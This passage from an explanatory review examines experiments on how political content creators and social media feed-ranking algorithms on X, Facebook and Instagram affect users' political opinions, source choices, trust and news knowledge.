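People who followed non-political creators moved slightly to the right before the election. They also spent more time on social media, and Chmel and colleagues suggest that what they saw there was more conservative than they were. Some of the gap between them and people who followed progressive creators therefore comes from this shift, not from what the progressive creators said.

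The trial provides little evidence about omission. The mostly political creators chose their material one-sidedly, with 30% of their videos criticising the Republican Party and 5% the Democratic Party. But the news questions, such as which state the Democratic vice-presidential candidate governed, did not test whether followers had missed stories that were bad for the Democrats.

### Trust in the creators

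In the creator trial, unlike the television studies, participants rated how much they trusted the sources they had started to follow. After a few months they found their creators fairly trustworthy, rating them a little below 4 out of 5 on average. In January, they trusted the rarely political creators about 0.3 points more than the mostly political ones.

The mostly political creators nevertheless gained more authority on political topics. Their followers were 9.5 points more likely to say they would turn to creators first for political information, an increase of about half. Followers of the rarely political creators showed no such change. People can therefore trust a creator who talks about cooking, and believe her occasional remark about health insurance, without seeing her as a source to consult about politics. Followers of the rarely political creators also did not notice that their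 feeds had become more political, which may have made them less likely to question what they heard.

Chmel and colleagues found that following creators did not reduce people's trust in scientists, doctors, journalists or election boards. At least over five months, creators seem to have added to people's existing sources rather than replaced them.

The rarely political creators changed views about policy about as much as the mostly political ones did, but the mostly political ones changed opinions of the parties more. Participants watched roughly 60 videos from their creators, of which about 12 were political for the rarely political creators and 46 for the mostly political ones. Chmel and colleagues conclude that the rarely political creators were more persuasive per political video and attribute this to trust.

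The per-video comparison is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups. A creator's first few political videos probably have more effect than her fortieth, so a creator who makes few will look more persuasive per video even if viewers trust her no more than they trust other creators. The two groups of creators also differed in other ways, including the help that the Better Internet Initiative gave with their policy videos. People who trusted their creators more changed their views more, but the researchers could not assign trust at random, and people may trust a creator because they are already inclined to agree with her.

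The texts and emails also help separate the effect of the message from that of the messenger, because they covered much the same policy issues without a creator. They increased gifts to liberal causes by less than half as much as the rarely political creators did. The creators' personal appeal may explain the difference, but so may attention, since nobody paid participants to read the messages. Some of the paper's authors manage the Better Internet Initiative and so have an interest in the result, although only the academic authors handled the data.

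Participants' interest in their assigned creators lasted longer than the Fox viewers' interest in CNN. In the month after the last quiz, they still watched several of the creators' videos a week. They were also about 40 percentage points more likely than the control group to answer questions about the new videos correctly, without payment. But a platform keeps showing people the accounts they follow, whereas a Fox viewer has to change the channel to see CNN, so convenience may explain the difference more than loyalty does.

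Chmel and colleagues point out that their effects were slightly larger than those of the CNN trial, even though 60 short videos last only an hour or an hour and a half and the Fox viewers watched more than 20 hours of CNN. But the audiences were very different. The Fox viewers were committed Republicans who watched a lot of news, while the creators' followers were younger and mostly less partisan. The progressive creators also seem to have had more influence on people who were not Democrats or who used social media less, though the trial was too small to be sure.

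A shorter trial with young adults, in *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026), found no such effect. Chmel and colleagues report that a month of exposure did not change the students' attitudes. A month may be too short for people to come to trust a creator, or the effect may depend on an election campaign.

Neither trial studied people who had followed a creator for years by choice. Chmel and colleagues expect such followers to be easier to persuade because they trust the creator more. But they also cite work by Kim and York in which loyal followers lost interest in Instagram influencers who suddenly began to talk about politics after the Israel–Hamas conflict started. Participants in the trial by Chmel and colleagues had to keep watching if they wanted to pass the quizzes.

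### Whether these results hold outside the United States

All of these studies took place in the United States, which has two main parties, openly partisan cable channels and easy access to the other side's news. The results probably apply best to countries with similar media. Chmel and colleagues note that slanted media generally have larger effects outside well-established democracies, so the American figures may be too low for many other countries.

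New news habits may also last longer in other settings. Chmel and colleagues mention an experiment by Chen and Yang in which participants in China could get around the state's internet controls and read foreign news. Once encouraged to read it, they developed an interest they had not shown before. The Fox viewers had always been able to watch CNN and had chosen not to, while the Chinese participants may not have known what foreign news offered.

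The effect of a new source therefore probably depends on what people's other sources leave out. A Turkish viewer who starts following an independent journalist on YouTube may hear about events that government-controlled television never reported, whereas an American who follows a new creator could usually have found the same story on another channel.

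## Field experiments that change what a feed shows

Television viewers choose a channel, but a ranking system on a social platform selects much of what users see each time they open the app. Researchers can change the ranking for a random half of a group of users and compare the two halves, which avoids self-selection.

### How a ranked feed picks posts

Companies do not publish everything about their ranking systems and often change them, but an engagement-ranked feed generally works like this:

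1. The system collects posts that it could show the user. Some come from accounts she follows and others, on platforms such as X, from accounts she does not follow.
2. It predicts how likely she is to react to each post in various ways. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter, which became X that July, predicted ten kinds of reaction. They included replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.
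3. It combines the predictions into one score for each post, in which some reactions count for more than others.
4. It puts the posts with the highest scores at the top, records what the user does, and uses that record in later predictions.

Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. The system estimates a 3% chance that the patient with the recalled tablets will like a newspaper's report on the recall and a 0.2% chance that she will reply to it, so the report scores 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. For an activist's post about a cover-up at the regulator, it estimates a 1% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so that post scores 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21. She sees the activist's post first, although she might reply only to say that it is wrong. The calculation doesn't measure whether a post is true or whether its author knows anything about medicines, much as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model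 of a platform that seeks only engagement.

The ranking could change whom she relies on by changing what she sees now. If activists' posts push the newspaper's report off her screen, she hears about the recall from activists. It could also show her accounts that she then decides to follow. If she switches to a chronological feed, the first effect should end at once, but posts from the accounts she followed will keep appearing. An experiment that only turns the ranking off could therefore miss much of the effect the ranking has already had.

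### Turning X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both effects. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. The researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, and about 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

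Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so some had to switch feeds and others did not. The table shows the percentages in the four resulting groups at the end of the experiment.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities that matched Republican ones (average) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
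| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Took an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions by 5 to 7 percentage points on the three opinion questions and by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. People who switched the other way did not change measurably. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how warmly they felt towards the two parties. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

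After seven weeks, the people who switched to the ranked feed held much the same views as those who had used it all along. We would expect this if the ranked feed had changed its long-standing users' views before the experiment began. But people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more often white and more often college graduates. Gauthier and colleagues found that these differences did not explain why only one of the switches had an effect, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

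To see what the ranking changed, the researchers paid some participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their chronological and ranked feeds. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds but only 11.3% of those in the ranked feeds. Ranking raised the share from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3% and the share from entertainment accounts from 42.4% to 51.6%. Conservative and liberal news outlets each lost more than half their share, while activists on both sides gained. Overall, the share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, but the share of liberal posts hardly changed.

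The fall for news organisations may come partly from how often they post. A newspaper that posts forty times a day takes up a lot of space in a chronological feed, but loses that advantage when a system ranks posts by expected reactions. Whatever the cause, the user hears less from people whose job is to report the news and more from campaigners, who have the kind of interest that Goldman advised novices to look out for.

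The ranking also affected whom people followed. Among the 2,387 participants who shared their account names, those who switched to the ranked feed followed a larger number of conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological one, but not a larger number of liberal accounts or news outlets. The researchers calculated that if the switchers went back to a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than for people who had never left it. This matches what most Americans who get news from influencers told Pew, that they happen to come across it.

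Gauthier and colleagues conclude that people keep the accounts they find through the ranking after they turn it off. They infer this indirectly, because participants who left the ranked feed afterwards followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who stayed. Nobody tracked the same people as they followed an activist on the ranked feed and then kept that activist on the chronological one. The last row of the table fits the explanation less well than the others. If years of ranking lead people to follow conservative accounts, long-standing users of the ranked feed should follow many more of them than people on the chronological feed, but the figures were 9.8% and 8.0%.

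Other evidence suggests that people seldom drop accounts. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment in which nudging the followers of misinformation accounts did not change whom they followed. Ranking may also concentrate attention on fewer accounts. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that without ranking, users' reactions would spread more evenly over the accounts they already follow, instead of going mostly to those that similar users like.

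The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is good evidence that ranking changes which accounts people see and choose to follow, but weaker evidence that it changes whom they regard as an authority on facts. People can follow an activist without believing them, and Gauthier and colleagues did not ask participants how much they trusted the accounts they had added. Most of the questions were also about opinions rather than facts.

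### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The largest earlier experiments found almost no effect on attitudes. Academics ran them with Meta on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* describes three of them. One put users' feeds in chronological order, another removed reshared posts, and another reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third.

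In the experiment led by Andrew Guess, switching people to a chronological feed changed how much political content they saw and led them to use the platforms less. Ranking appeared to protect Facebook users from untrustworthy sources, whose share of content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. But three months of a chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes or on hostility between the parties.

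This agrees with half of the X experiment, in which turning off the ranked feed for people who already used it, as Meta did, also had no measurable effect. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, Meta's users in 2020 kept seeing the accounts they had found through years of ranking. Experiments that remove the whole platform should then have larger effects, and there is some sign of this. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised, and a 2020 trial in which people who did so reported somewhat less support for Trump, although that result fell short of the researchers' own threshold for significance.

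In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment to test the idea that Facebook surrounds people with others who agree with them. They first measured how common this was. The median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those on the other side. Only about one user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, so extreme bubbles were uncommon, though few people saw much from the other side.

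From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers moved all content from like-minded sources further down the feeds of a random half of 23,377 users. The share of such content fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the freed space went to sources without a clear political side, and a smaller part went to sources on the other side. Users also saw less from sources that Facebook had flagged for repeatedly posting misinformation. When they did see a like-minded post, they were more likely to react to it than the control group was.

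None of the eight main outcomes changed measurably. These included hostility towards the other party, views on issues, and belief in claims that suited the user's own side, such as false claims about election misconduct. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. Users also reported no real change in how much they used like-minded outlets outside Facebook, so they apparently did not go elsewhere to replace what they had lost.

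One reason may be that so little of Facebook was about politics. Treated users saw about 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143, but only 6.9% of what the median user saw was political. At that rate, the trial removed three or four political posts a day from people who also watched television and talked to their friends.

Without reshared posts in their feeds, people saw far less political news and scored 0.07 of a standard deviation lower on questions about it. A feed can therefore teach people about current affairs even when it does not change their opinions.

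### Whether Meta's own changes affected the result

Meta altered its ranking while the chronological experiment was running. Around the election, the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, they were meant to slow the spread of viral content and moderate inflammatory posts more strictly. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that these changes made the comparison feed unusual and that Guess and his colleagues did not report them. Readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

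Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of the news users viewed fell by about 24% after the election, at the time of the emergency changes. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed in the experiment had 59. If the emergency changes had reduced that figure by 24% throughout, the normal ranked feed would have had roughly 59 / 0.76, or 78. Ranking would then have reduced untrustworthy content by only 22% compared with the chronological feed, instead of 41%. The changes probably covered only the second half of the experiment, which would make the correction smaller. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of false claims about the election could have hidden part of the changes' effect.

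Guess and his colleagues published a reply alongside the criticism, according to Courthouse News. They had already acknowledged in the original paper that the results might have differed with another ranking system. That is a fair defence against readers who generalise too far, but it does not fully answer Bagchi and colleagues, who complain that the comparison feed changed partway through and that readers did not know.

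The dispute is mainly about what users saw, but it also bears on their attitudes. People on the chronological feed saw considerably more untrustworthy content than the control group, yet their views did not measurably change, which suggests that such content had little effect over three months. But the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually strict version of Facebook's ranking, so it cannot show whether the normal version influences people.

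Meta had agreed in advance that it could not block the publication of any results. Even so, the project's independent observer described the arrangement as "independence by permission", according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary on a newer study from the same project. The X experiment needed no permission, because any user could choose either feed. But Gauthier and colleagues had a much smaller sample and relied on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed. They also could not tell whether X changed its ranking during the seven weeks.

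### What users react to and what they want

A chronological feed differs from a ranked one in many ways at once. Other studies have looked at particular kinds of post.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in a mixed order without knowing which feed each came from. The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 of a standard deviation each, and expressed much more anger. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents.

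Users also rated whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, and they did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had chosen. A system that counts a reply or a long look as a sign of interest can therefore be wrong about what people want. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets people said they valued, it contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the user. People who choose their own sources may thus end up with calmer ones that still favor their side. The researchers asked people what they wanted to see, not whom they trusted. Users also rated the tweets only once, so the study does not show lasting effects.

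In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), an early version of a paper published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether hostile posts change people's feelings. They built a browser extension that reordered X's ranked feed while people used it. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of hostile content, such as support for partisan violence or undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used the extension for ten days, with no changes to their feeds for the first three.

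One trial pushed the flagged posts down, so that users saw 91% fewer of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, these users became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did. The other trial inserted about 11 flagged posts a day, an increase of 23%, and its users became 2.5 degrees colder. Adding a few hostile posts thus seems to have changed users' feelings about as much as removing nearly all of them, though both estimates are imprecise. Most participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers the researchers wanted. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings the day after the trial ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

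In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same approach for much longer. They tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. One moved up posts that showed compassion and reasoning, and moved down insults and outrage. Another inserted news on subjects that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views. Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees.

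The inserted news made up as much as 15% of the feed but did not improve people's knowledge of the news. Users who received it also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news can be unpleasant and that it may have replaced posts people valued. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so a platform that made the same change everywhere might have a larger effect.

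Users had not chosen the inserted outlets. In a trial published in 2021, the economist Ro'ee Levy instead invited Facebook users to subscribe to outlets on the other political side. Stray and colleagues report that this narrowed the gap in feelings by about one degree. Levy also found that Facebook's ranking was less likely to show people posts from the other side's outlets, even when they had subscribed to them. A Facebook user who deliberately adds an unfamiliar source may therefore not see many of its posts, while X's ranking led people to follow activists they had not been looking for.

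### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from describing tiny effects as either present or absent. Stray and colleagues found a significant reduction in hostility of 0.027 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues reported no measurable effect, but most of their estimates fell between −0.03 and 0.03, so the two results are compatible. The change in opinions on X was about four times as large, so it needs another explanation.

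The results may differ because only the X experiment gave a ranked feed to people who had been doing without it. Another possible reason is that nearly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, so changing the ranking on X could affect far more political material. The experiments also measured different outcomes, and people may change their view of a current event, such as an investigation of Trump, more easily than they change their party or their dislike of opponents.

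What the researchers changed in the feed probably mattered more than how long the experiment lasted. Piccardi and colleagues singled out hostile posts and changed people's feelings within a week. Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources, including harmless posts, and found no measurable effect after three months.

Platforms also change. Gauthier and colleagues note that their results may depend on the platform owner's preferences. Elon Musk's ownership cannot be the whole explanation, though, because earlier research they cite found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company in 2022. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes how Facebook came to show less news than it did during the 2020 experiments. Meta also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in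 April 2025, as UTS notes. Because of these changes, repeating the 2020 trials today would not test the same platform.

The experiments also measured different things, and few measured what people believe to be true. A dash in the table means the subject was not a main outcome.

| Experiment | Beliefs about facts, or knowledge | Whom people follow or use as sources | Political opinions | Feelings towards the other party |
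|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking turned on | – | More conservative activists | More conservative | No change |
| Guess and colleagues, ranking turned off | No change | – | No change | No change |
| Nyhan and colleagues, fewer like-minded posts | No change | No change in outlets used outside Facebook | No change | No change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts moved | – | – | – | Warmer with fewer such posts, colder with more |
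| Stray and colleagues, five new rankings | No change | – | – | Slightly warmer |

None of these five experiments made trust in particular sources a main outcome. *Following News on Social Media Boosts Knowledge, Belief Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) did measure trust, but it had people follow news organisations on social media instead of changing how their feeds were ranked. All three outcomes named in the title increased. By contrast, Stray and colleagues found no gain in knowledge when they inserted news into people's feeds. People may learn more from a source they have agreed to follow than from one that simply appears, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies also differed in their participants and questions.
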